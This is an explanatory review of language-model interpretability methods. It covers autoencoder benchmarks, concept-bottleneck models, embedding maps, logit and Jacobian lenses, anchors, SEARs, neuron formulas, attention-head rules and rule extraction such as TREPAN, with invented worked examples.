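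Progress on better autoencoder designs is hard to measure. Chanin found that two of six standard benchmarks could give an autoencoder worse scores the longer it trained, and that the benchmarks' rankings of similar autoencoders were almost unrelated to each other. On the most reliable benchmark, a classifier using a single feature identified properties of text with 76% accuracy across 113 datasets, and one using five features reached 80%. Chanin also cites studies that question whether autoencoders are as good as methods trained on labelled examples. An ordinary probe is probably better for a concept that someone can already name and label. Autoencoders make more sense for finding properties nobody has thought of, but misleading names for those properties are also the hardest to catch.

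### Models with concepts built in

Developers can make a model use named concepts from the start instead of searching for concepts afterwards. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs whose team includes Madsen, the survey's first author. The team had a language model tag 44 million short passages, merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained an annotator to label the rest of the training text. The concepts range from broad topics to matters of style such as sarcasm.

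Steerling-8B processes text much like other language models until just before the output. There, a concept module splits the result into named concepts and a remainder, so that the score of each possible next word y is a sum:

score(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is whatever no named concept accounts for. For example, a score of 2.5 for the word "disappointing" might consist of 1.6 from "film criticism", 0.7 from "negative tone" and 0.2 from the remainder.

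The Guide Labs team holds concepts to the same standard of faithfulness as highlighted words, and splits it into two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the attribution predicts the effect of a change. If the concept "film criticism" contributes 1.6 to a score, removing it should lower the score by about 1.6. Validity means that training prepared the model for that kind of change, which rules out setting a concept far outside its training range. A probe fails on agreement because its accuracy doesn't predict the effect of a change.

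Agreement is exact for Steerling's concepts because the score is a sum, but only at the last step. The layers that decide how active "film criticism" is are as opaque as in any other model. A concept's name can also be wrong even when both conditions hold. In the team's example, a variable called "sports" also carries hidden information about gender, so its label is incomplete even though its contribution is correct. The team therefore also requires that labels be accurate and that the named concepts account for a stated share of the prediction, since the remainder could otherwise account for most of it.

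The constraint seems to reduce performance only slightly. The concept module makes up 4% of the model's weights. The team trained models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computing power and found a small penalty that stayed constant with scale. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Those models also differ from Steerling-8B in their training data and in how they generate text, so the comparison with and without the module is better evidence of the constraint's effect, though it comes from smaller models.

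## Explanations in terms of the vocabulary

A vocabulary explanation is a global explanation that shows how a model relates the words in its vocabulary to each other. The words serve as labels, so nobody has to collect examples of a concept first. Most of these explanations start from the embedding table, which holds the embedding of every word.

Madsen and colleagues suggest that neutral words among the positive or negative ones could indicate a bias in the dataset. For example, a sentiment classifier's table can be expected to put "dull", "clumsy" and "tedious" close together. If "subtitled" is in the same group, that is a reason to check the training data, where perhaps most of the subtitled films got bad reviews.

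### Projecting and rotating the embedding table

Embeddings usually have hundreds of numbers, so nobody can see these groups directly. Projection keeps only a few directions, often two so that the words fit on a page. Rotation keeps all the numbers but turns the axes, in the hope that each new axis will have a meaning. An invented table with four words and two numbers per word shows the difference:

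| Word | Embedding | After rotation | Projected onto "good" minus "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) | 1.41 |
| bad | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) | −1.41 |
| comedy | (1, −1) | (0, −1.41) | 0 |
| drama | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | 0 |

Neither original axis means anything on its own. The first, for example, has "good" and "comedy" on one side and "bad" and "drama" on the other. Rotating the points 45 degrees clockwise moves (x, y) to ((x + y)/√2, (y − x)/√2), which makes the first axis sentiment and the second genre. The rotation preserves all distances between words and can be reversed, so it loses no information. Projecting onto "good" minus "bad" keeps only the sentiment axis, so "comedy" and "drama" both land on 0 and can no longer be told apart.

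Principal component analysis chooses the projection automatically by finding the directions along which the words vary most. In this table they vary equally in every direction, so the choice is arbitrary. The method would pick sentiment if "good" and "bad" were twice as far from the centre, or genre if "comedy" and "drama" were. The direction with the most variation isn't necessarily the one the user cares about.

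Another popular method, t-SNE, turns distances into probabilities that two words are neighbours. It calculates these probabilities for the embeddings and for a two-dimensional picture, then moves the points in the picture until the two sets match as closely as possible. Words whose embeddings are close tend to stay close in the picture, but its axes have no meaning.

Users can also choose the direction themselves. Madsen and colleagues describe how Bolukbasi and colleagues measured gender bias by projecting words onto the difference between "she" and "he". To depend less on one pair, Bolukbasi's team also combined several pairs, such as "daughter" and "son", by taking the first principal component.

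Rotating a table with hundreds of axes requires a rule for choosing among the possible rotations. Park and colleagues looked for a rotation that leaves only a few large values in each row or column. A reader can then interpret each axis from the few words that score highest on it.

### The word-intrusion test

People can see a theme in almost any short list of words, so researchers need to check that the theme is real. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) describes the standard test, in which a person tries to pick the intruder out of five words shown in random order. The other four words have the highest values on one axis. The intruder is in the bottom half of that axis but in the top 10% on some other axis. In one set, "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder was "identity". If people pick out the intruder much more often than the 20% expected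 from guessing, the other four words probably have something in common.

Human judges are slow, and some researchers have replaced them with a formula. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) uses a distance ratio,

DistRatio = average over axes of (InterDist / IntraDist)

where InterDist is the average distance from the top words to the intruder, and IntraDist is the average distance among the top words. Park and colleagues used a similar ratio. Madsen and colleagues object that this largely invalidates the test, because the experimenter used the same numbers to choose the words.

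Suppose a useless table has "spoon" at (3, 1), "Tuesday" at (3, −1) and "yellow" at (−1, 2). The top two words on the first axis are "spoon" and "Tuesday", and "yellow" is the intruder. The top words are 2 apart and "yellow" is an average of 4.6 from them, so the ratio is 2.3 and the formula easily identifies the intruder. But a person would have no idea which word to pick, which is the correct result because the axis has no meaning.

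A language model is a better substitute, because its knowledge of the words doesn't come from the table being tested. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) asked GPT-3.5 which of five words did not fit, and repeated each question with the intruder in each position. The results were consistent with those from three human annotators. In both sets of results, the original axes of word2vec, an embedding table, were less interpretable than axes from independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. The axes usually had a clear meaning at only one end.

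*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) adapted the test to sparse autoencoder features. A language model sees four passages that activate a feature and one that activates only other features, and has to find the odd one out. It sees whole passages because many features are active on several tokens at once.

Passing any of these tests shows that an axis or feature makes sense to a reader, but the model may not use it.

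### Why the embedding table isn't enough

The table has one entry per word, whatever the sentence, so "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor" use the same entries. A word's position on a map therefore can't show that "unfulfilling" lowers the invented classifier's score by 1 when it is alone and by 3 when it is next to "but".

Closeness on the map doesn't show how a model uses a word in its predictions either. "Suspense" and "drama" might sit side by side, far from "handsome", even if neither affects the score. Researchers also often map ready-made embeddings before training a model for the task, so the map can't show how the trained model uses them.

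Madsen and colleagues would like vocabulary explanations to use other information, such as feature attributions combined over many texts. For the invented classifier, averaging each word's Shapley values over the inputs that contain it gives 2 for "handsome", −1.5 for "unfulfilling", −0.5 for "but", and 0 for "suspense" and "drama". This list does describe the predictions, although it doesn't show the link between "but" and "unfulfilling".

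### Reading an activation as a list of words

Activations do depend on context, and there is a simple way to relate them to the vocabulary. A language model's last step compares its final activation with one vector for each token, and the closer the match, the higher that token's score. These vectors form the unembedding matrix, W_U. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to an activation h from an earlier layer:

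scores = W_U h

Suppose the four invented embeddings also serve as the unembedding matrix, and an activation is (0.5, −2). Multiplying and adding gives 2.5 for "comedy", 1.5 for "bad", −1.5 for "good" and −2.5 for "drama". The top two words would fit equally well with a text about a bad comedy or one about a comedy that followed a bad film.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, report that the lists tend to be diffuse in early layers and narrow towards the final output in later ones. They point out that the method assumes all layers use the same coordinates. If an early layer stored everything rotated 90 degrees clockwise, "good" would be at (1, −1) and the logit lens would return "comedy".

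The tuned lens is meant to correct this with a conversion for each layer, trained to make the result match the model's final output. It doesn't always help. *LatentLens* (2026) tested it on activations that language models compute for pieces of an image. On four models where the logit lens had scored between 7.1% and 34.3%, the tuned lens scored 1.8 percentage points higher on one and lower on the other three.

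Matching the final output may also be the wrong goal. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a question that required it to identify Mars before answering "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network, skipping the intermediate step. The logit lens showed "Mars", but gave fragments such as "vah" in layers before the 58% mark.

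Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". It uses gradients to estimate how a small change in an activation affects the final activation, both at the same token and at later ones. Averaging these gradients over a thousand texts gives one matrix J for each layer:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t

scores = W_U × norm(J h)

where t and t′ are positions in the text and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The top words are therefore those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write now or later.

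Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts where they knew which intermediate word to expect. The Jacobian lens recovered that word best on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. In another experiment, they prompted the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped the direction for the model's choice ("soccer") in the activations with the direction for another word ("rugby"), and the new word reached the model's top five answers in 88% of trials.

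The method partly guarantees that result, because it defines each direction by its effect on the word the model writes. Swapping an intermediate word is a harder test. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, an outside assessment that Anthropic requested, discusses a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne. In the middle layers, swapping the intermediate word ("France") worked much better than swapping the answer ("Paris"). That is hard to explain if the direction for "France" affects the answer only because it resembles the one for "Paris". The reviewer's team repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B and found that on some prompts the two swaps worked about equally well, so the evidence there is weaker.

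The results may not extend to every model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that they did not replicate on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the effect depends on model size.

Even a good lens produces only a ranked list of tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate tokens, and a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the words are related. Activation verbalisers can write out such relations, but may invent some. Gurnee and colleagues also found some lists they couldn't interpret. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first in an early layer, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top of the list.

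The reviewer therefore recommends the Jacobian lens more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. A commenter on the review tested whether the lens could detect when a model was silently following a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a method based on word counts scored 0.690, a smaller difference than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

### Describing a feature by the words it promotes

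Multiplying the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature by the unembedding matrix also gives a list of the words that the feature makes more likely when it is active. A name based only on the texts that activate the feature can miss this effect.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

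They compared three ways of describing a feature. A language model wrote the description from texts that activate the feature, from the words given by the unembedding matrix, or from the words whose scores changed most when the researchers amplified the feature. Each description then faced two tests:

- **Input test:** a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate it more on average.
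- **Output test:** the researchers amplify the feature while the model continues phrases such as "I think", and do the same with two random features. The description passes if a judge model can use it to pick the right set of texts out of three.

On the output test for one group of Gemma-2 features, descriptions from activating texts passed 49% of the time, compared with 57% for those from the unembedding matrix and 55% for those from amplification. Guessing would give 33%. The order reversed on the input test. For individual neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, for example, descriptions from activating texts passed 86% of the time, compared with 71% for the unembedding matrix and 74% for amplification. Combining all three generally did best on both tests, so they seem to capture different facts about a feature.

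The researchers also read the first two kinds of description for 100 features where each had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the rest, the promoted words were either more general than the activating texts or reflected a different aspect of the same feature.

Word lists can also help find texts that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that had never been active on a reference collection of texts and wrote prompts based on the words each one promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62% of the features taken from the model's main stream of activations, but only 9% of those from its feed-forward layers. A single listed word was often enough to activate a feature.

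However, many features don't promote any coherent group of words. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, checked whether each feature's top words were similar in spelling and in embedding, and whether its effect was concentrated on a few words. Only 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B met all three conditions. These shares are somewhat arbitrary because the cut-offs were the median values for one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. Its early features were more closely tied to the model's input words than to its output words.

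When a feature does have a coherent list, the list predicts its effect well. Liu and Deng switched off such features and measured the change in the score of each one's top word. They compared each feature with a similar one that lacked a coherent list, and the change was larger for the coherent feature in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. But a coherent list isn't always meaningful. One feature that met all three conditions promoted "Ex", "ex", "EX" and "exh", which share little besides their spelling.

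The other features may still matter. Some change which earlier words the next layer attends to, and others may track a token's position in the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may struggle with such features, because the vocabulary has no natural words for them.

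## Rules for one part of a model's behaviour

Every rule pairs a condition on the input with something that the model, or a part of it, then does. For example, the rule "if a review contains both 'but' and 'unfulfilling', the prediction is negative" can show that "but" matters to the invented classifier only when "unfulfilling" is also present, which a list of words with scores can't show.

Rules for a whole model have to give the right output for every possible input, which is hard to achieve for a large network. Researchers have had more success with smaller targets, such as one prediction, one kind of mistake or one neuron. The rule's condition can then be short enough to read, and researchers can check it by running the model.

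### Anchors: enough to hold one prediction in place

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for a few words that keep a prediction the same, whatever happens to the rest of the text. To test a set of words A, their program makes altered copies z of the input x and runs the model f on them. Two numbers describe the result:

precision(A) = share of the copies containing A for which f(z) = f(x)

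coverage(A) = share of all copies that contain A

A set counts as an anchor if its precision is at least 0.95, and the program prefers the anchor with the highest coverage. The invented classifier has only eight inputs, so every set of words from the full review can go in one table:

| Words kept | Inputs containing them | Of these, negative | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 5 | 0.63 | 1 |
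| handsome | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1/2 |
| but | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 1/2 |
| unfulfilling | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 1/2 |
| handsome, but | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/4 |
| handsome, unfulfilling | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/4 |
| but, unfulfilling | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |

The anchor consists of "but" and "unfulfilling". It leaves out "handsome", even though "but" had the smallest Shapley value of the three words.

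For longer texts the program can't try every set of words. It starts with no words, adds one at a time and keeps the ten most precise candidates at each step, running the model on more copies when the estimates are too uncertain to rank the candidates. Precision is therefore estimated, and is guaranteed to reach the threshold only with high probability. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) points out that the default software looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the highest coverage, because computing coverage takes a lot of computer time and short anchors tend to cover more. An explanation originally took a few seconds to a few minutes, and *MAnchors* (2025) speeds this up by reusing rules from earlier inputs.

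Madsen and colleagues group anchors with highlighted words, since both pick out words from the input. But an anchor is also a claim about other texts. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME gives "not" a positive weight in a sentence containing "not bad", and a reader might wrongly expect "not" to be positive in "not good" too. The anchor "not, bad" is safer because it doesn't apply to "not good".

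They tested this on 26 students with some training in machine learning. The students saw a model's predictions, then one explanation, and predicted the model's output on new cases. They could also answer "I don't know". The table gives the share of their predictions that were correct, with the share of cases they were willing to predict in brackets:

| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
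|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 55% (80%) | 68% (89%) | 100% (43%) |
| Re-arrest after prison | 83% (64%) | 98% (55%) | 98% (25%) |
| Questions about a first picture | 62% (40%) | 58% (72%) | 93% (32%) |
| Questions about a second picture | 68% (31%) | 76% (54%) | 99% (27%) |

On the income task, this works out at roughly 61 right and 28 wrong predictions per 100 cases with LIME, against 43 right and none wrong with an anchor. Much of the benefit of anchors came from students knowing when not to guess. But after a second explanation on the same task, LIME users were slightly more accurate (90% against 87%).

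Low coverage is the main weakness of anchors. A rule that repeats the entire input is always an anchor, and a prediction close to the decision boundary may need a rule almost that specific. The model gave a 57% probability that one man earned over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine conditions, including his age, race, job and schooling. For one model that predicted re-arrest, the average anchor applied to 4.8% of cases, although ten anchors chosen to complement each other could cover about half. Another weakness is that two anchors with opposite predictions can apply to the same case.

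Precision also depends on how the program alters the text. Ribeiro and colleagues swap words for similar ones of the same part of speech. In the table above, each word appears in half of the copies. If "handsome" appeared in only one copy in ten, "unfulfilling" alone would have a precision of 0.95 and qualify as the anchor, though it doesn't guarantee the prediction in the review itself.

Günther and colleagues proved that an anchor with precision below 1 rules out nothing about the model's behaviour on particular inputs if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. The tree's few exceptions could be the very inputs the user cares about. Anchors become informative if their precision is exactly 1 or the tree has limited depth. The result matters more for a rejected applicant who wants to know about one specific change than for someone who meets cases at random, as the students did, and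 so by definition rarely meets an exception.

### Word swaps that often break a model

Each paraphrase that SEA finds exposes one mistake. Ribeiro and colleagues turn these paraphrases into replacement rules, called SEARs, that cause the same mistake in many texts. Suppose changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" changes a model's answer. Their program proposes several rules that would produce this edit, from the general "What → Which" to the narrower "What color → Which color". The rules can also use parts of speech, as in "What + noun → Which + noun".

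The program drops any rule that preserves the meaning less than 90% of the time. "What → Which" fails because it also produces "Which is he doing?" The program then selects a small set of the remaining rules that together turn as many correct predictions as possible into wrong ones. A person removes any that still change the meaning.

For a classifier of film reviews, changing "is" to "was" made 4% of the correct predictions wrong. Changing "movie" to "film" did so for 2%, and changing "film" to "movie" for 1%. In the published examples, changing "movie" to "film" turned negative predictions positive, and changing "film" to "movie" turned positive predictions negative. The classifier had apparently learned that "film" is the more favourable word, which neither rule shows on its own.

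Finding such rules by hand is difficult. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 26 people with graduate training an interface for trying out their own rules, then asked them to review 20 of the program's:

| | Questions about pictures | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions broken by the experts' rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Correct predictions broken by the SEARs they accepted | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| SEARs accepted, out of 20 | 8.7 | 17.3 |
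| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes spent reviewing SEARs | 10.1 | 5.4 |

The experts rejected more than half of the rules for questions about pictures, so the program's check of meaning isn't reliable enough to use without expert review.

Developers can also use rules to fix a model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied the accepted rules to the training data and retrained both models on the enlarged set. The share of predictions that the rules could break fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for questions about pictures and from 12.6% to 3.4% for reviews, while ordinary accuracy changed little.

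A SEAR doesn't give the conditions under which it flips a prediction. On the invented classifier, "but → yet" applies to four of the eight inputs but flips the prediction only for the full review. A developer would learn that the classifier treats the two words differently, but not that the difference depends on "handsome" and "unfulfilling". Even the rule that broke 4% of the correct predictions left the other 96% unchanged, so these rules describe a model's weak spots more than its usual behaviour.

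### Formulas for when a neuron fires

A neuron is a single number in a network's activations, and it fires when that number is above a threshold. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, search for a logical formula that is true in the same places the neuron fires. For images, the formula applies to each pixel and combines labels such as "water" and "blue". For text, it applies to each pair of sentences and combines words, parts of speech and how many words the two share.

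The overlap score, intersection over union, measures the match:

IoU = places where the neuron fires and the formula is true / places where at least one of these holds

Suppose a neuron in the invented classifier computes bu, so it fires on the two inputs containing both "but" and "unfulfilling". The formula "but" is true for four inputs, including those two, so its IoU is 2/4. The formula "but OR unfulfilling" is true for six inputs, so its IoU is 2/6. The formula "but AND unfulfilling" is true for exactly the two inputs on which the neuron fires, so its IoU is 2/2, a perfect match.

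A real search involves over a thousand concepts, so Mu and Andreas use beam search. They score each concept on its own, keep the ten best, extend each of these with another concept using AND, OR or NOT, and repeat. One neuron in an image network was labelled "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Another had the single-word label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with ten concepts, which meant sports grounds other than football fields, raised its score to 0.17.

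Those low scores are typical. The average IoU was 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. If a formula and a neuron picked out equally many pixels, an IoU of 0.099 would mean that each shared only 18% of its pixels with the other. Mu and Andreas also read the formulas for 128 neurons and judged that 31% of the neurons fired for at least some unrelated things.

Beam search can miss the best formula, because two concepts that match badly on their own may match well together. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a search for image networks that provably finds the best formula of the permitted kind. Between 10% and 40% of beam search's formulas were not the best available when concepts overlapped. But a better search can't help if the right concept isn't on the list. Mu and Andreas found a neuron that seemed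 to detect vertical rails, a concept missing from their labels, so its formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape".

The language network's task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One neuron's formula mostly described sentence pairs that shared over 75% of their words, which is close to the shortcut that the HANS dataset was built to expose. The better a formula described a neuron, the less accurate the network tended to be when that neuron fired (a correlation of −0.60). In the image network, the correlation was positive (0.31). Mu and Andreas suggest that simple word rules are too crude for judging what follows from a sentence, so a neuron that fits one well is probably a shortcut.

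### Rules inside an attention head

*Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) derives rules from the weights of GPT-2 small, whereas a formula fitted to a neuron's behaviour doesn't use the weights. The rules describe features found with sparse autoencoders in the outputs of the model's attention heads.

At each position t in the text, an attention head compares the current token with itself and every earlier one, and divides its attention among them. The weights aₜᵢ, for attention from position t to position i, add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of what it reads at each position. Friedman and colleagues write each activation that enters the head as a sum of input features, where feature k has direction dₖ and strength fₖ(xᵢ) at position i. The strength of an output feature u is then

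strength of u at t = σ( Σᵢ aₜᵢ Σₖ fₖ(xᵢ) value(k) )

value(k) = dₖᵀ W_Vᵀ u

where W_V is one of the head's weight matrices and σ typically turns negative numbers into 0. The value score therefore measures how much feature k promotes u once the head attends to it. The attention weights depend on the features too:

aₜᵢ ∝ exp( Σ_q Σₖ f_q(xₜ) fₖ(xᵢ) attn(q, k) )

attn(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K dₖ

Here q is a feature of the current token, and W_Q and W_K are two more of the head's matrices. A high attention score means that a token with feature q attends strongly to an earlier token with feature k. Three kinds of rule follow from the two scores:

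- **Skip-gram rule:** if attn(q, k) is high and value(k) is positive, then k followed later by q activates u. One feature in the first layer is active on "then" when "If" came earlier.
- **Absence rule:** if another feature k′ attracts even more attention from q and has a negative value score, its presence suppresses u. One feature is active at the end of web addresses ("://" followed by "com"), but much less so if "twitter" is in the text.
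- **Counting rule:** if some tokens promote u and others dilute or oppose them, the result depends on how many there are of each. One feature tends to be stronger when "games" appears several times.

This example of an absence rule uses invented numbers. Suppose exp(…) is 4 for "://" and 1 for each of four other tokens, and the value score is 1 for "://" and 0 for the others. Then "://" gets 4/8 of the attention, so u has strength 0.5. Now add "twitter", with exp(…) of 8 and a value score of −0.1. The total rises to 16, and the strength falls to 4/16 − 0.1 × 8/16 = 0.2. Most of the drop occurs because "twitter" reduces the attention on "://". The real feature seems to work the same way, since its value score for "twitter" is only slightly below zero.

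People who label features from the texts that activate them most strongly would probably miss this rule, because "twitter" doesn't appear in those texts. They would label this feature "web addresses."

Friedman and colleagues used 24,576 input features for each layer of GPT-2 small, which allows about 600 million pairs of q and k. For each output feature, they kept the 100 input features with the highest value scores and, for each of those, the 100 features that attend to it most. They ranked these 10,000 pairs by their scores or by gradients, and predicted that the output feature would be active if any of the top pairs appeared in the text.

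With around 100 skip-gram rules, this worked well for most features, though features in later layers fitted worse and needed more rules. Absence rules were common: even when the researchers checked only the strongest pair for each feature, they found a suppressing feature in most cases overall, and for more than a quarter of features in the first layer. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the suppressing feature. For first-layer features, each copy of a suppressing word that the researchers inserted into a text weakened the output feature further. They isolated only a few counting rules.

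The rules probably fit less well than the test suggests. Friedman and colleagues compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with random texts that didn't activate it at all, which rarely contain near misses such as a Twitter address. They also assumed that one feature per token decides the outcome, though a head may attend to "If" only when that word is nearby.

The number of rules is also a problem. The researchers trained 2,048 output features for each of the model's 144 attention heads. At 100 rules per feature, the heads of this small model from 2019 would need nearly 30 million rules. Each input corresponds to a single token only in the first layer, so in later layers the conditions refer to features that need explanations of their own.

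### From firing to the answer

Friedman and colleagues illustrate their rules with "[Canadian city] … speaks → English", but in their experiments the right-hand side is a numbered feature, with no description of which words that feature makes more likely. The formulas from Mu and Andreas also don't describe a neuron's effect on the output, but the gap is smaller because they studied the last hidden layer, where each neuron has a visible weight for each label.

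A rule can predict perfectly when a neuron fires even if the model's output doesn't depend on that neuron, just as a probe can find a property that the output doesn't depend on. Even a neuron that contributes to the output may make no difference to it, because other neurons outweigh it or have the same effect.

The neuron that computes bu fires exactly when "but" and "unfulfilling" are both present. If we replace its output with 1/4, its average over the eight inputs, the full review's score becomes 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the prediction flips to positive. Without "handsome", the same replacement changes the score from −3 to −1.5, and the prediction stays negative. So the rule for when the neuron decides the prediction is "handsome AND but AND unfulfilling", which is narrower than the rule for when it fires.

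Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, look for rules of this second kind. Their method, MechaRule, uses ablation, which here means replacing a neuron's output with an average value. They tested it on three open models that had to add, subtract, multiply or divide two numbers below 300:

1. A language model compares problems that the target model gets right and wrong, and proposes yes/no properties such as "first operand divisible by 3", which supplement a small set that the researchers defined by hand. RuleSHAP, a program for extracting rules, combines the properties into rules that separate successes from failures.
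2. A gradient-based score shortlists the neurons that seem relevant to that difference, which left about 43,000 in one of the models.
3. The program ablates the shortlisted neurons in groups. If a group clearly flips fewer than 20% of the answers, the program discards all of it. Otherwise it splits the group in two and repeats, until it reaches single neurons.
4. For each neuron that remains, RuleSHAP writes a rule predicting which answers will flip when that neuron is ablated.

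A rule passed if its predictions correlated at 0.70 or higher with the actual flips on problems not used to write it.

| Model | Problems answered correctly | Influential neurons found | Neurons whose rule held on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 |

For every correct answer in all three models, ablating at least one of these neurons on its own made the answer wrong, though GPT-J answered very few problems correctly. Ablation could also correct mistakes. For 72.8% of Qwen2-7B's wrong answers, ablating some single neuron made the answer right.

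The result for Qwen2-7B needs some caution. When Sovrano and colleagues wrote and scored the rules on all the problems, only 41 of that model's neurons had a rule that passed, compared with 114 on the unseen problems. Rules that generalise should usually fit the whole set too, so the higher number may partly reflect which problems were in the test. The choice of replacement value also matters. When the replacement was an observed value close to the overall average, the method found rules for 50 of the model's neurons, compared with 135 in the main experiment.

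The group search was reliable for the strongest effects. Where Sovrano and colleagues were able to ablate every shortlisted neuron separately, they confirmed that the group search had found all 89 neurons in the strongest category for breaking correct arithmetic, using 2% to 4% as many ablations. It missed most neurons whose removal corrects mistakes, finding only 11 of 168 in Qwen2-7B. Ablating a whole group can hide the benefit of removing one of its members.

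Ablation and the gradient-based score also ranked mostly different neurons highest. In Qwen2-7B, 42 of the 50 neurons with the largest ablation effects were in two early layers. None of the 50 with the highest gradient-based scores were in those layers, and 37 were in a single late layer. Sovrano and colleagues think that gradients give higher scores to neurons close to the output, while ablation finds the neurons that the model needs to produce its answer.

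Even a rule that passes shows only that a neuron is necessary for certain answers, not that it is enough to produce them. The method may also miss a neuron if other parts of the model can do the same job. The rules cover only properties that the researchers or the language model proposed. If models do arithmetic with many small heuristics, as earlier work suggests, a reader could use 114 such rules to predict which sums would go wrong without each neuron and still not know how the model adds 127 and 58.

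## Rules for a whole model

The invented classifier is small enough to have an exact rule. The prediction is positive when "handsome" is present, unless "but" and "unfulfilling" are both present. This rule gives the right output for all eight inputs, but it doesn't reveal the formula, because a classifier with the score s = h − bu would make the same eight predictions.

For a large network, researchers use rule extraction programs, which look for a set of rules that gives roughly the same outputs as the network. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, counted 81 methods for networks that pass data through their layers in one direction. The earliest dates from 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s, and interest has recently returned. Most of the methods suit networks with few layers.

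### Fidelity and accuracy

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, measure extracted rules in two ways. Accuracy is how often the rules give the correct label, and fidelity is how often they give the same label as the network.

The rule "positive if 'handsome' is present" has a fidelity of 7/8 to the invented classifier. It errs only on the full review, because it leaves out "but" and "unfulfilling". The rule "positive if 'handsome' is present and 'unfulfilling' is absent" also scores 7/8. It disagrees with the classifier about "handsome unfulfilling suspense drama", which a human reader would call negative. This makes the rule more accurate than the classifier, but a rule meant to describe the classifier should reproduce its mistakes.

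### TREPAN: querying the network and fitting a tree

Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box. They run it on many inputs and fit a simpler model, usually a decision tree, to its predictions. Each path through the tree is a rule with a list of conditions and a prediction.

TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's method, goes like this:

1. Replace the label of every training example with the network's prediction, and start with a tree that has a single leaf.
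2. Pick the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the share of inputs that end up at that leaf, and fidelity here covers only those inputs.
3. Collect at least 1,000 examples for the leaf. If the training data has too few, generate new ones that meet all the conditions on the path, and label them by running the network.
4. Find the single condition that best separates the network's predictions. Then try adding more conditions to form an m-of-n test, which is true when at least m of its n conditions hold.
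5. Stop splitting a branch when the network almost certainly gives one prediction for everything in it. Stop altogether when the tree has 15 tests.

Suppose a tree for the invented classifier first tests for "handsome". The four inputs without it are all negative, so that branch is finished. Half of the inputs reach the other branch, where "positive" is right for three out of four, so that branch's value in step 2 is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The test "at least 2 of {but, unfulfilling}" then separates the one negative input from the other three, and the tree matches the classifier on every input.

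Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree directly from the data:

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
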